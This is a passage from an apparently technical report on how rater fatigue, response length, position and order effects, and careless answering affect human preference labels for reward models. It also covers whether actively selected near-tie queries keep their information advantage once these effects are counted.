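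The tasks also rely on memory to different degrees. A person listing last month's gifts has to recall them and may stop too soon when tired, while the candidates' attributes are all on the screen. In the African survey, the declines were smaller for questions with fixed lists, which gave people reminders, although those questions also covered different topics from the others.

Session length matters less than one might expect. Jeong and colleagues found a decline within a 40-minute phone call, while Hanson and colleagues found none in a survey that took about an hour. Pay doesn't explain the pattern either. People on Mechanical Turk chose steadily through 30 questions for $1.25. In Austria, Hanson and colleagues randomly offered vouchers worth €10 or €25, and the effects of questionnaire length did not differ significantly between the two.

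Another reason is that the studies measured different things. In household surveys, each item a respondent omits lowers the total. Choice experiments measure how strongly attributes influence choices across many people, so if a tenth of respondents started guessing, the measured influence of each attribute would fall by only about a tenth. The candidate study could easily miss a change of that size.

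The choice experiments are the closer match for preference queries, since raters also choose between options they can see. But even the longest of them cover only a small part of a working day. At 45 seconds per comparison, 30 choices take about 23 minutes and the experiment with 96 choices would take 72 minutes, while a six-hour shift contains 480 comparisons.

Carelessness also saves more time for raters who read long responses than for people who compare candidates in a table. Skipping half of a short table saves a few seconds, while skimming two 300-word responses instead of reading them can save more than a minute, or more than an hour over 60 comparisons.

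### Long comparisons

A long comparison is harder to judge even when the rater is fresh, and it adds more to the rater's total work. Thirty pairs of 300-word responses contain 18,000 words, which take an hour to read at 300 words a minute, while thirty pairs of one-sentence responses take a few minutes. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to how tired a rater is likely to be, and developers would do better to count words or minutes.

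Bansak and colleagues measured how a comparison's length affects people's responses to that same comparison. Each person made 15 choices, and the team randomly varied how many attributes it added to the four it wanted to study. In the first experiment, people chose between US Senate candidates described with up to 35 extra facts each, such as the name of a famous relative. The team tried to choose facts that people wouldn't use to guess a candidate's party or policies.

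The irrelevant facts modestly weakened the effect of relevant ones on people's choices. Among Mechanical Turk respondents, belonging to the respondent's own party raised a candidate's share of the choices by 19.8 percentage points with no extra facts, and by at least 14.7 points with any number of them. The survey company's respondents were somewhat more affected, with the effect of a candidate agreeing with them about same-sex marriage falling from 19.0 points to 12.2 when all 35 extra facts were included.

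Extra attributes did more harm when they were relevant. In the second experiment, 3,307 people chose between hotel rooms, and the extra attributes were things guests might care about, such as the material in the pillows.

| Room feature | Effect with no extra attributes | Effect with 18 extra attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Free standard internet rather than paid fast internet | 30.3 points | 13.1 points |
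| Ocean view rather than mountain view | 17.5 points | 8.2 points |
| King bed and small couch rather than queen bed and large couch | 9.8 points | 3.7 points |

Bansak and colleagues attribute the decline to satisficing, but some of it would occur even if everyone read every line. Suppose an ocean view is worth one unit of value. If the rooms are otherwise equal, people choose the view 73% of the time. Now suppose one of the rooms, chosen at random, also comes with a breakfast worth two units. People choose the view 95% of the time when the breakfast comes with it and 27% when it doesn't, which averages 61%. The view has less effect because the breakfast also influences the choice. In the study, the effects shrank similarly when people rated each room separately, so competition between features within a forced choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

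All the effects fell by roughly the same proportion, so the features kept their relative importance. That is reassuring for a hotel survey in which every comparison is equally long. But when a reward model learns from long and short responses together, lower consistency on the long pairs would make it underestimate the differences between the responses in those pairs.

The experiment also suggests that the effect of length depends on what the extra text contains. Obvious filler may make two responses tedious to compare, but if each response has twenty relevant points, the rater has to make twenty judgments. Comparing how often raters agree on long and short responses would not separate these effects, because prompts that need long answers are often harder in other ways. A developer could instead borrow the method of Bansak and colleagues by adding irrelevant or relevant sentences to both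 responses in a pair and checking how often raters' choices change.

### A fatigue rate from AI labelling

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports how rater fatigue affected three ways of recording preferences between pairs of responses. Five professional raters picked the better response, five used a five-point scale, and five used Du's own method, in which raters move sliders to show how much they support and oppose each response, and the remainder counts as hesitation. Du reports that quality declined by 0.08 per hour for simple choices, 0.06 for the five-point scale and 0.03 for the sliders.

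These figures are too vague to use. Du doesn't define quality or give margins of error, and with only five raters per method, one person who tires quickly could produce the whole difference. The paper also doesn't report randomizing the order of the examples, so the later ones may have been harder.

If quality means something like consistency, the hourly decline for simple choices can't continue through a full shift. Raters who made simple choices gave the same answer 73% of the time when they judged an example again a week later. If that figure fell by 8 percentage points an hour, it would reach 49% after three hours, about the same as tossing a coin.

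Simple choices in Du's study took an average of 45 seconds each. At 300 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 225 words, with none left to think. Unless the prompt and both responses were very short, raters must have skimmed. Raters who used the sliders took only 38 seconds, although they had four settings to adjust instead of one button to press. They may have been relieved not to have to commit to one response, as Du argues, or they may just have been faster workers.

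Du's figures also don't show whether tired raters guess more often or rely more on a shortcut such as judging by length. Extra labels can make up for guessing, but not for a shortcut that more raters adopt as they tire.

### When raters drift in the same direction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest a more specific shared drift, in which raters under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation. The stress could come from distressing prompts about self-harm or abuse, or carry over from other jobs, such as labelling violent material for safety filters. This is a hypothesis, as the evidence about stress comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the paper doesn't show that stress changed any rater's preferences between responses.

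If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in the altered state, and the state raises their chance of choosing a response by δ, its share of all votes rises by f × δ. In one of the paper's illustrations, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so a response that should get 50% of the votes gets 53%, and the reward model overrates it by 0.12 units. Hiring ten times as many raters under the same conditions leaves f and δ unchanged, so averaging does not remove the error. Checking whether raters agree doesn't help either, because raters who share a bias agree with one another.

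Reinforcement learning can magnify such a small error. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, and the weaker the penalty, the more a difference in reward changes the model's output. In the idealised formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, an error of r units multiplies the odds of the favoured response over the other by exp(r/k), where k is the strength of the penalty. An error of 0.12 units raises the odds by 13% when k is 1 but more than triples them when k is 0.1.

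Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the answers of raters in the same group. The effective number of independent raters is

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48.

Correlation among raters makes the average less precise even if the groups' errors cancel out. This is a separate problem from bias, which shifts the average in one direction and can occur even with independent raters. According to the paper, nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so the 0.1 is only an illustration.

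Developers hold the data that could test the hypothesis. They would need to know who gave each label and when, what that rater had seen beforehand, how long they had worked and when they took breaks. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's preference for validating responses should grow with exposure to distressing material. The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after analysts accounted for the topic, the language model version and changes to the instructions.

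Records alone might not show the cause, because supervisors may give distressing work to particular raters. A stronger test would randomly assign raters to a distressing or neutral batch and then give everyone the same comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose examining finished models for unusually validating replies to people in distress. That would be easier for outsiders but much less conclusive, since a company may have deliberately trained its model to be warm.

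### Whether hard queries tire raters faster

Fatigue reduces the advantage of informative queries only if it affects them more than ordinary queries. Choosing queries carefully could also reduce fatigue. With 33% fewer labels to collect, a developer could cut a session from 90 comparisons to 60 and let raters stop before they tire. A developer who keeps sessions the same length and hires fewer raters gives up that benefit.

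We don't know whether a run of hard queries tires raters faster than a mixed run. The most relevant evidence comes from the Dutch health survey. Even the people with harder questions showed no decline, but more of them quit, and those who quit may have been the ones who tired most. Sawtooth Software varied the complexity of its three studies, but its summary doesn't include separate results for the most complex one.

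The 30-choice study of presidential candidates randomly assigned people to see between 4 and 20 attributes per candidate. A faster decline among those who saw 20 would suggest that demanding comparisons are more tiring. But these people also faced a longer table on their last choice, so the effect of the earlier work would still be mixed with the difficulty of that choice. To separate the two, researchers would have to give one group a run of hard queries and another a mix of hard and easy ones, then ask both groups the same questions.

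## Order effects and why close comparisons are exposed to them

Raters who barely prefer one response to the other may pick the one they read first. This is an order effect, a change in answers caused by the position of options on the screen or the order of queries or criteria. The previous query can change how a rater judges the next one, and the order of criteria such as accuracy and tone can change how much each one counts. Developers can measure and correct position bias fairly easily, but the influence of earlier queries is harder to remove, especially when an algorithm decides what to ask next.

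### A small push on a close choice

A simple model of position bias adds a constant, b, to the value of whichever response comes first. If d is the value of A minus the value of B and A comes first, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b))).

A positive b favours the first response, A, and a negative b favours the second. Suppose b is 0.4. When the two responses are tied, the rater picks A 60% of the time instead of 50%. When A is better by 2 units, the figure only rises from 88% to 92%. The bias is the same in both cases, but it changes more answers when the rater has little reason to prefer one response over the other.

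Moving A from second place to first raises its share of the choices by 20 percentage points at a tie, by about 8 points when d is 2, and by less than 2 points when d is 4. Near-ties are therefore more exposed to position bias even if raters are no more biased on them. To show that close comparisons make raters more biased, a study would have to find that b is larger when d is small.

Position bias can also come from a subset of raters who always pick the first response. Suppose 20% of raters do this and the rest have no position bias. At a tie, a response again gets 60% of the choices when shown first and 40% when shown second. But a response that is better by 2 units wins 90% of the time when shown first and 70% when shown second, so the gap is still 20 points. A developer can tell the two patterns apart by checking whether the gap shrinks on easy queries.

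### What random positions can fix

If a developer always shows the newest model's response first, the reward model can't separate d from b, and with b at 0.4 it will overrate the newest model by 0.4 units. Randomising the positions solves most of this problem. When the responses are equally good, A wins 60% of the time in first place and 40% in second, which averages 50%. When A is better by 2 units, it wins 87.4% of the time on average, so a model that ignores position estimates the difference as 1.94. A developer who records the positions and estimates b can remove the remaining error.

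The remaining loss of information is small. At a tie, the Fisher information about d, p(1 − p), falls from 0.25 to 0.24 when b is 0.4, so the developer needs about 104 answers instead of 100. Estimating b adds little to that number if thousands of queries share the same value of b.

The choices of a rater who always picks the first response depend only on position, so they carry no information about the responses, and no correction can recover any. In the group where 20% of raters behave this way, the average answer at a tie carries 0.17 units of information, a third less than with careful raters. Yet the first response gets 60% of the choices, just as it does when everyone has a b of 0.4, so the overall split doesn't show how much information the developer has lost.

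Clicking on the first response after finding both equally good is as harmless as flipping a coin, provided that the positions are random.

### Evidence from polls and chatbot ratings

The largest set of experiments comes from telephone polls. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, analysed 548 experiments from 149 Gallup surveys. In each, about half the respondents heard two answers in one order and the rest heard them in reverse. An answer gained an average of 2.19 percentage points by coming last rather than first. The last answer had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first answer in only 1.8%.

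People tend to favour early options in printed lists but later ones on the telephone, where hearing the second answer interrupts their thinking about the first and the second is fresher in their minds when they reply. We therefore can't assume that raters who read two responses on a screen will favour the same position as people who hear two answers.

If opinion is evenly divided, a gap of 2.19 points corresponds to a b of about −0.04. The b of 0.4 in the example is about ten times that size, which would be a severe bias by the standards of these polls.

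Order mattered more when questions were hard to understand. The effect was 1.9 points larger when the possible answers were full sentences than when they were single words. It averaged 2.9 points among people who hadn't finished high school and 0.6 points among those with at least some college education. It also grew by about 0.03 points with each question that came before, or about 2 points over 70 questions. But Holbrook and colleagues found no such trend among the 285 experiments that came after 20 or fewer questions.

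These patterns fit the theory that satisficing causes order effects, but they don't show that near-ties are especially vulnerable. The study measured how difficult the wording was, but a short, clear question can still be hard to decide. Gallup also didn't assign easy and hard wording to the same topics at random, so the questions may have differed in other ways.

There is less evidence about people who judge chatbot responses. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, showed or played pairs of responses to 94 people, one response after the other. People rated the second response 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between text and audio. The ratings didn't drift over the 20 pairs in a session.

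Participants also said which response they preferred and could declare a tie. When people who read the responses declared a tie, their two ratings differed by an average of 3.3 points. When they picked a winner, the median difference was 34 points. A shift of 2.6 points could therefore decide a near-tie but would rarely reverse a clear preference. This is an inference from these figures. Broukhim and colleagues report an order effect across all pairs, but do not report that it is larger for close pairs.

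They recommend collecting ratings for audio, partly because nobody can adjust a binary choice for order afterwards. That is true of a single choice, but with many choices and a record of the positions, a developer can estimate b and correct the reward model.

Raters often see two text responses side by side, which may reduce the advantage of being second. *Cheems* (2025), a guide to building Chinese reward models, found that human annotators had no significant preference for either position, while GPT-4o generally favoured the later response. The paper doesn't report separate results for close pairs.

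*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. But the human figure may not measure position bias. The paper attributes the even split to random positions, and if the researchers shuffled the responses after people voted, the figure would be about 50% even if everyone had picked the first response they saw.

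### Paid reviewers and similar images

*The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (White and Peek, 2025) comes closest to showing that order matters more when the options are similar. Thirty paid reviewers compared images from the Hubble telescope with a reference image in three phases. They first marked every similar image among 15, then chose the most similar of six, and finally the most similar of three. The images became more alike with each phase because the researchers used earlier answers to select them.

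Reviewers favoured the images closest to the reference image on the screen, although the images' positions were random. This bias was largest in the third phase, which had the most similar images. White and Peek suspect that reviewers picked a nearby image when none seemed better than the others. If so, most of these choices only broke ties, which fits the finding that the bias barely affected the final estimates of similarity.

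Factors other than similarity could also explain the result. The third phase had fewer images per page than the others and came last in an 87-day project. People may also find side-by-side images easier to compare than two blocks of text, so the result might not apply to text.

### Asking again with the options swapped

Averages can hide position bias if raters have opposite habits. If half always click left and half always click right, each side gets 50% of the choices, but none of the answers are useful. Repeating a pair with the positions swapped exposes both groups.

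Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) ran new versions of eight published choice experiments on political topics for *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. The 3,289 respondents answered five questions and then saw the first one again with the left and right options reversed. They chose the same option between 73.0% and 80.7% of the time, depending on the experiment.

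To turn agreement into an error rate, Clayton and colleagues assume that each person has a true preference and reports the opposite with probability τ. Agreement of 75% then implies that τ is about 0.15, by the earlier formula for repeated answers with τ in place of p. But a rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with no added error, would also agree with themselves 75% of the time if the options differed by about 1.8 units. Some of the error estimated this way may therefore be inconsistency that a reward model already accounts for.

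The agreement rate also doesn't show how much of the inconsistency comes from position. Measuring that requires comparing swapped repeats with repeats in the original order. Clayton and colleagues did this in three other surveys and found only small differences, but the comparison is not very sensitive. If raters share the same bias, swapping lowers agreement by the square of the position gap. When b is 0.4 and the responses are tied, the gap is 20 points, but agreement falls only from 52% to 48%. When d is 2, agreement falls by less than one point. A drop of 2 points could reflect a position gap of 14 points, so developers should also count how often the same response wins in each position.

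Clayton and colleagues found no systematic evidence that people were less consistent when the options were more similar. In one test, they measured agreement for 48 pairs of news articles in two samples. Pairs with high agreement in the first sample didn't reliably have high agreement in the second (correlation 0.23, not statistically significant). But the first sample had only about 50 people per pair, which gives each agreement rate a standard error of about 6 percentage points and could hide moderate differences between pairs.

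Similar options also aren't necessarily close in value for a particular person, and Shubatt and Yang found that people were less consistent when phone plans involved strong trade-offs. The result from Clayton and colleagues is therefore weak evidence that near-ties are safe. It also concerns consistency in general, not just position bias.

Another possible weakness of repeated queries is that raters may remember their first answer. For this reason, *FiRE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate machine translation, tested AI judges for position bias but not people. None of the 9,472 people in the surveys by Clayton and colleagues reported noticing a repeat, though some may have noticed without mentioning it. A striking chatbot response is also probably easier to remember than a table of attributes. Developers can avoid the problem by showing each order to a different random group, as Gallup did.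 This reveals the average position bias but misses opposite biases among raters that cancel out.

### What the last query leaves behind

Raters may judge a response differently because of what they have just read. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator noticed that they tended to give lower subjectivity scores to texts that came after several highly subjective ones. One person's impression is weak evidence, but the paper cites reports of similar effects in ratings of emotional intensity and product reviews, and in Beck and colleagues' (2024) work on hate speech and offensive language.

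Preference queries offer some protection against this kind of effect. If a run of excellent responses makes a rater stricter, they may think less of both responses in the next pair, but the difference between the two can stay the same. The problem is larger when the last query changes what the rater cares about. Someone who has just caught a serious omission may give more weight to completeness in the next pair.

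The rater in the earlier example cares equally about completeness and clarity, with weights of (1, 1). Suppose the previous query temporarily changes these weights to (1.2, 0.8). The table shows how often the rater would then pick response A, and compares this with the effect of a position bias of 0.4 when A comes first.

| Query | No order effect | Position bias | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
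| Similarity tie (0.1, −0.1) | 50% | 60% | 51% |
| Trade-off tie (2, −2) | 50% | 60% | 69% |
| Clear choice (2, 0) | 88% | 92% | 92% |

Position bias affects both kinds of tie equally. The change in weights has little effect on the similarity tie but a large effect on the trade-off tie, because the trade-off options differ widely on both criteria. A method that avoids similarity ties in favour of informative trade-offs therefore increases the influence of whatever is on the rater's mind at the time.

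Respondents in the Dutch health survey gave extra weight to the first and last attributes, which suggests that the order of criteria can change their weights in the same way. A rating form that asks about accuracy just before the overall choice might encourage raters to prioritize accuracy.

The arrangement of questions can affect how annotators label tweets. According to *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), a 2022 study found that annotators who answered two questions on one screen labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive language. In another arrangement, with the order of the questions switched, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%. These annotators labelled one tweet at a time, so the study doesn't show how the order of criteria affects choices between two responses, or whether the effect is larger for close pairs.

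Developers can randomise the order of criteria across raters. If half the raters have weights of (1.2, 0.8) and half have (0.8, 1.2), A wins the trade-off tie 69% of the time in one group and 31% in the other, so the errors cancel. Cancelling the influence of earlier queries in the same way requires a random query order, which an algorithm that chooses queries one at a time doesn't provide.

### When the algorithm sets the sequence

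An algorithm's queries tend to get closer during a session, so raters can seem to become more biased. With b fixed at 0.4 and the responses in random order, a rater picks the first response 54% of the time when the responses differ by 2 units and 60% of the time when they are tied. A developer who sees this rise might blame fatigue, although only the queries have changed.

The algorithm may also select similar queries in a row. In the earlier example of D-efficient selection, it chose the same trade-off tie four times before switching to a clear choice. If the first query makes completeness seem more important, the rater may favour the more complete response in the next three as well. The model then counts four separate answers in favour of completeness, even though one shift in attention may have influenced several of them.

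If a model describes raters correctly, its estimates can account for the fact that queries were chosen based on earlier answers. But the Bradley-Terry model has no terms for the effects of earlier queries. Adding them may not help much if hard queries always come late and similar ones always come together, because the data then contain few examples that could separate the effects of order from those of difficulty and similarity.

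Developers who collect labels in batches can have the algorithm choose a whole batch and then shuffle it separately for each rater. As in the studies of fatigue, the random order separates difficulty from time worked. It also means that the query before any given one varies from rater to rater. However, the algorithm can't learn from the answers until the batch is finished, so it may ask some questions that earlier answers have already settled.

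## How much of the expected information survives

Raters may give worse answers to carefully chosen queries, but choosing queries carefully still helps unless the worse answers lose more information than the selection gains. Simple formulas show how bad the answers would have to be to cancel the gain. Experiments that compare selected pairs with random ones provide a check, although in most of them an AI model supplied the answers.

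### The cost of random answers

Suppose a rater answers a share L of queries at random, whatever the options are, and follows the Bradley-Terry formula on the rest. L is the lapse rate, and the probability of picking A becomes

P = (1 − L)s(d) + L/2,

where s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Fisher information about d compares how sharply P responds to a change in d with how random the answer is:

I = (slope of P)² / [P(1 − P)].

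At a tie, the slope of s(d) is 0.25, and lapses flatten it to 0.25(1 − L). P stays at 0.5, so

I = [0.25(1 − L)]² / 0.25 = (1 − L)² / 4.

With no lapses, the answer carries the usual 0.25 units of information. A lapse rate of 20% leaves 64% of that, and a rate of 30% leaves 49%.

The loss is larger than the share of random answers because nobody can tell which answers are random. A developer who could identify the random 20% would delete them and keep 80% of the information. If they stay in the data, they also dilute the careful answers, and the developer needs 56% more labels to compensate.

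These figures apply to a reward model that allows for lapses. With a lapse rate of 20%, a model that doesn't allow for them estimates a difference of 1 as 0.78 and a difference of 2 as 1.42. It still estimates true ties as ties, but it shrinks large differences more than small ones.

### What a near-tie can afford to lose

If the features differ by the same amount in both queries and raters never lapse, a near-tie carries 0.25 units of information and a query with d = 1 carries 0.197. The near-tie loses this advantage if 11% of its answers are random and none of the easier query's are. If raters are paid by the hour, it also loses the advantage when it takes 1.27 times as long, even without random answers. If it takes 20% longer, about 3% random answers are enough to remove the advantage.

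The near-tie can tolerate much more random answering or delay when the alternative is a clear choice. A query with d = 2 provides 0.105 units of information, so the near-tie remains the better query until 35% of its answers are random or it takes 2.4 times as long. Whether hard queries are worth asking therefore depends heavily on what the developer would ask instead.

A near-tie's advantage depends on how many extra random answers it draws. If raters already guess on 10% of queries with d = 1, near-ties remain more informative until raters guess on 22% of them, so the allowance for extra guessing is still about 12 percentage points.

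The kind of near-tie also matters. By the rough Fisher scores from the earlier example, trade-off ties between completeness and clarity would remain more informative than the clear choice until raters answered 54% of them at random. The similarity tie was much less informative than the clear choice even with no random answers.

The same formula gives the lapse rate at which a published saving in labels disappears. If the selected queries are near-ties and raters never guess on randomly chosen queries, a method that saves 33% of labels loses its advantage when raters lapse on 18% of the selected queries. A method that saves 68% loses it at a lapse rate of 43%, and one that reduces labels tenfold loses it at 68%.

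The political surveys of Clayton and colleagues give a rough idea of plausible lapse rates. If respondents had firm preferences and every inconsistency came from guessing, 75% agreement on repeated questions would imply a lapse rate of about 30%. The true rate was probably lower, since people with weak preferences also change their answers. However, the surveys asked ordinary questions, so the figure doesn't show how much more often people would answer randomly when the options are nearly tied.

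### Guessing and inconsistency have opposite effects

Tired raters might guess equally often on easy and hard queries, which would increase the advantage of near-ties. A lapse rate of 20% leaves 64% of the information at a tie but only 43% when d = 2, so a near-tie goes from being 2.4 times as informative as a query with d = 2 to 3.6 times as informative.

Clear choices lose more of their information because it comes from rare events. When d = 2, careful raters pick the worse response 12% of the time, and how rarely they do so indicates how large the difference is. With a 20% lapse rate, raters pick the worse response almost 20% of the time, and about half of those choices are guesses.

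Fatigue has the opposite effect if it lowers choice consistency (the scale parameter λ) instead of causing lapses. The information about d is then λ²p(1 − p), where p = s(λd). At a tie, information falls in proportion to λ². On a clear choice, a lower λ also makes the answer less predictable, which offsets part of the loss.

| Difference in value | Information from a careful rater | Share left with 20% lapses | Share left when λ falls to 0.75 |
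|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 64% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.197 | 58% | 62% |
| 2 | 0.105 | 43% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.045 | 24% | 107% |

The last figure is above 100% because a careful rater almost always picks the better response at d = 3, just as they would at d = 4. A slightly inconsistent rater makes enough mistakes to show how large the difference is, provided the model uses the correct λ.

When λ falls to 0.75 on every query, the near-tie's lead over the clear choice shrinks from 2.4 to 1.7. This fits Hauser and Toubia's proof that designers should balance the options less when respondents are less accurate.

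A developer who sees answers getting worse therefore needs to know whether the raters are lapsing or their λ has fallen, and very easy queries can help distinguish the two. When d = 6, a rater with a 20% lapse rate picks the worse response 10% of the time, while a rater whose λ has fallen to 0.75 does so about 1% of the time.

### Applying the square rule to surveys

The square rule allows a rough estimate of whether simpler questions make up for the information they lose. In the Dutch survey of health states, level overlap reduced the number of attributes that differed in each pair from five to two and raised λ from 0.75 to 1.00. By the square rule, that rise in λ multiplies information by (1.00/0.75)² = 1.78. If information is also proportional to the number of attributes that differ, overlap multiplies it by 2/5 = 0.40. Together these give 1.78 × 0.40 = 0.71, so the simpler questions would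 still be 29% less informative.

With purple shading in both versions, overlap produced a small net gain in information instead of a loss. It raised λ from 0.76 to 1.25, which multiplied information by 2.71, for a net factor of 1.08. Overlap has to raise consistency by 58% to break even, and the increase was 64% with the shading but only 33% without it.

This is only an illustration. It assumes that all five attributes matter equally, that their levels differ by similar amounts in both designs, that respondents have the same tastes, and that every pair is a near-tie. If many pairs were clear choices, the harder questions would have lost less information to low consistency, and overlap would look worse than these figures suggest. Jonker and colleagues optimised the two designs separately, so the true share of raw information could differ from 40%.

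The American trial by Bridges and colleagues lends some support to counting differences. The harder questions had six differences instead of about four, which implies an advantage of 6/4 = 1.5 and matches the theoretical figure. The measured advantage was 1.21, so about two-fifths of the expected gain survived (0.21 of 0.5), though inconsistent answers may not explain the whole shortfall.

Strong trade-offs can remove more of the information. In the phone-plan experiment by Shubatt and Yang, the strongest trade-offs raised the rate at which people contradicted themselves from about 5% to at least 20%. For the same difference in cost, the logistic formula implies that λ falls by about 43%, which would leave a third of the information from a near-tie.

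Even so, the trade-off tie between completeness and clarity began with 4.8 times the score of the clear choice, so it would still be ahead by a factor of 1.5 after losing two-thirds of its information. Most of the benefit of asking the harder question would be gone, but some would remain if raters took no longer to answer it and didn't fall back on a shortcut.

### Small, moderate or large gaps

Three studies of language models reached different conclusions about which pairs to label: *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), Shen and colleagues' work on D-efficient selection, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026).

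| Study | Recommended pairs | Who supplied the labels | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Small predicted gap in reward | A reward model, PairRM | One Llama model |
| Shen and colleagues | Moderate gap and varied features | Open-source reward models | One of three small models in each test |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Large predicted gap in quality | A large language model | 30 models from 12 families |

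None of these labellers gets tired. Yang and colleagues chose a reward model as the labeller partly because human labels are expensive and might be inconsistent if different people labelled each batch. Using a reward model makes selection methods easier to compare, but it removes the human behaviour that could cancel the methods' gains.

Yang and colleagues had a Llama model with eight billion parameters write eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They used the model's own implied rewards to predict the gap between responses, then trained it on pairs with small, large or random gaps using DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Training on small-gap pairs worked better than training on random pairs, and training on large-gap pairs worked worse. After the model had trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps, adding the remaining 5,000 made it worse. The information formulas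 can't explain this decline, because in them an extra answer never leaves the model with less information.

A pair with a small predicted gap may still be an easy choice for the rater. The Llama model's predicted winner matched the label about 55% of the time for small-gap pairs and 61 to 63% of the time for large-gap pairs, so it predicted the labels poorly for both.

Prediction errors also make selected pairs easier to judge than the model predicts. Suppose true differences in value are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, and the model's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1. Pairs that the model predicts to be exact ties will differ by about 0.7 units on average, and raters who follow the formula will pick the better response about two times in three.

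Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two datasets about helpful and harmless responses. D-efficient selection, which selects for both uncertain answers and varied features, produced the best reward models and the most stable results. Selecting only the least predictable answers, or only the largest gaps, worked less well.

One of their results shows how using an AI labeller can hide the effort a query would take a human. Every selection method became more efficient when it could pair responses to different prompts. A reward model scores each response separately, so such a pair is no harder for it than any other. A human rater would have to read both prompts and then decide, for example, whether a recipe answers one better than a poem answers the other.

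### Better labels or better examples

Melikidze and colleagues' results suggest that the best pairs depend on what the developer trains. They tested each set of pairs once by training a reward model and once by fine-tuning a language model with DPO. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| How the pairs were selected | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
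| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| One strong and one weak model, with no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

The team treats differences below 0.008 for language models and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse language model than choosing pairs at random, but made no clear difference to the reward model.

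For the method in the last row, the developer uses no judge and assumes that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters always writes a better response than one with 0.6 billion. Labels assumed in advance provide almost no information about preferences, yet these pairs produced the best language model. DPO trains a model to write more like the preferred response and less like the rejected one, so much of the benefit probably came from the contrast between the two texts.

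The same pairs produced by far the worst reward model, as we would expect from the information formulas. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of diversity, since all the responses came from two models.

The reduction in labels also differed. With large-gap selection, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, only a third fewer. A developer who uses DPO may therefore need far fewer labels by selecting pairs that raters find easy, while one who needs a reward model has a smaller gain to lose.

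Large gaps don't always help DPO, however. Yang's team found that they did harm, and Oh and colleagues found that they made almost no difference. The source of the responses may explain why these results differ from those of Melikidze's team, which could pair responses from a strong model with responses from a very weak one. In the other two studies, all the responses came from the model being trained, so even the largest gaps may have been modest.

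Selecting pairs sometimes protected a model's general abilities, a benefit that information formulas don't measure. When Oh and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to avoid harmful responses, some runs with random pairs badly damaged those abilities. In one setting, the model's average accuracy on standard tests fell by 12 percentage points with random pairs and by less than half a point with selected ones. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

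### Tests on human choices

Human labels can show whether the gains persist when people make ordinary mistakes. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, trained reward models on pairs of short movements by simulated robots. They compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, testing each with random pairs and with pairs chosen for information gain. Each model started with eight pairs, then learned from 60 others out of a pool of 150,000.

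With simulated raters, choosing pairs for information gain significantly improved three of the five methods and made no significant difference to the other two. Choosing pairs whose answers were least predictable didn't improve on random selection for either of the two most accurate methods. This is to be expected, since that rule ignores how much the options differ.

When crowd workers supplied the labels, none of the five methods did better with selected pairs than with random ones, and none predicted the workers' choices well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers' preferences differed from one another, which a model designed for a single rater can't represent.

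Careless answers could have produced the same result. The simulated raters picked the worse movement roughly 5 to 15% of the time, but their mistakes came from the Bradley-Terry formula and so fell mainly on close pairs, where the model predicts them. People who guess make mistakes on easy pairs too. Even with simulated raters, the gain from selection was small for some methods, and noisier labels could easily have hidden it.

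Human error doesn't always cancel the gain. Melo and colleagues reported savings of 33% and 68% using people's real choices between summaries. Their method also selected varied prompts and learned from text instead of robot movements, so we can't tell which difference explains the better result.

In both studies, people had made their choices before any algorithm selected the pairs, so neither could detect a decline caused by a session full of hard pairs.

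Participants in the user study by Bıyık and colleagues answered the selected queries, but the study included no random queries for comparison, so it can't show how much of the advantage over random selection remains when people answer.

### When earlier mistakes choose later questions

Adaptive selection can distort the estimates even when it makes them more precise, because questions that depend on earlier answers also depend on the errors in those answers. Hauser and Toubia found this problem in the survey program that chooses balanced pairs for rating.

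A small example shows how the bias arises. Suppose a handle on a laptop bag is worth 12 points to a respondent and a logo is worth 10. The program first asks how much more the handle is worth. The correct answer is 2, but the respondent is equally likely to answer 4 points too high or 4 too low. The program then asks for the value of whichever feature seems to be worth less, because that question looks closer to balanced, and the respondent answers correctly.

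- If the first answer is −2, the handle seems to be worth less. The respondent values it at 12, so the program estimates the logo at 14.
- If the first answer is 6, the logo seems to be worth less. The respondent values it at 10, so the program estimates the handle at 16.

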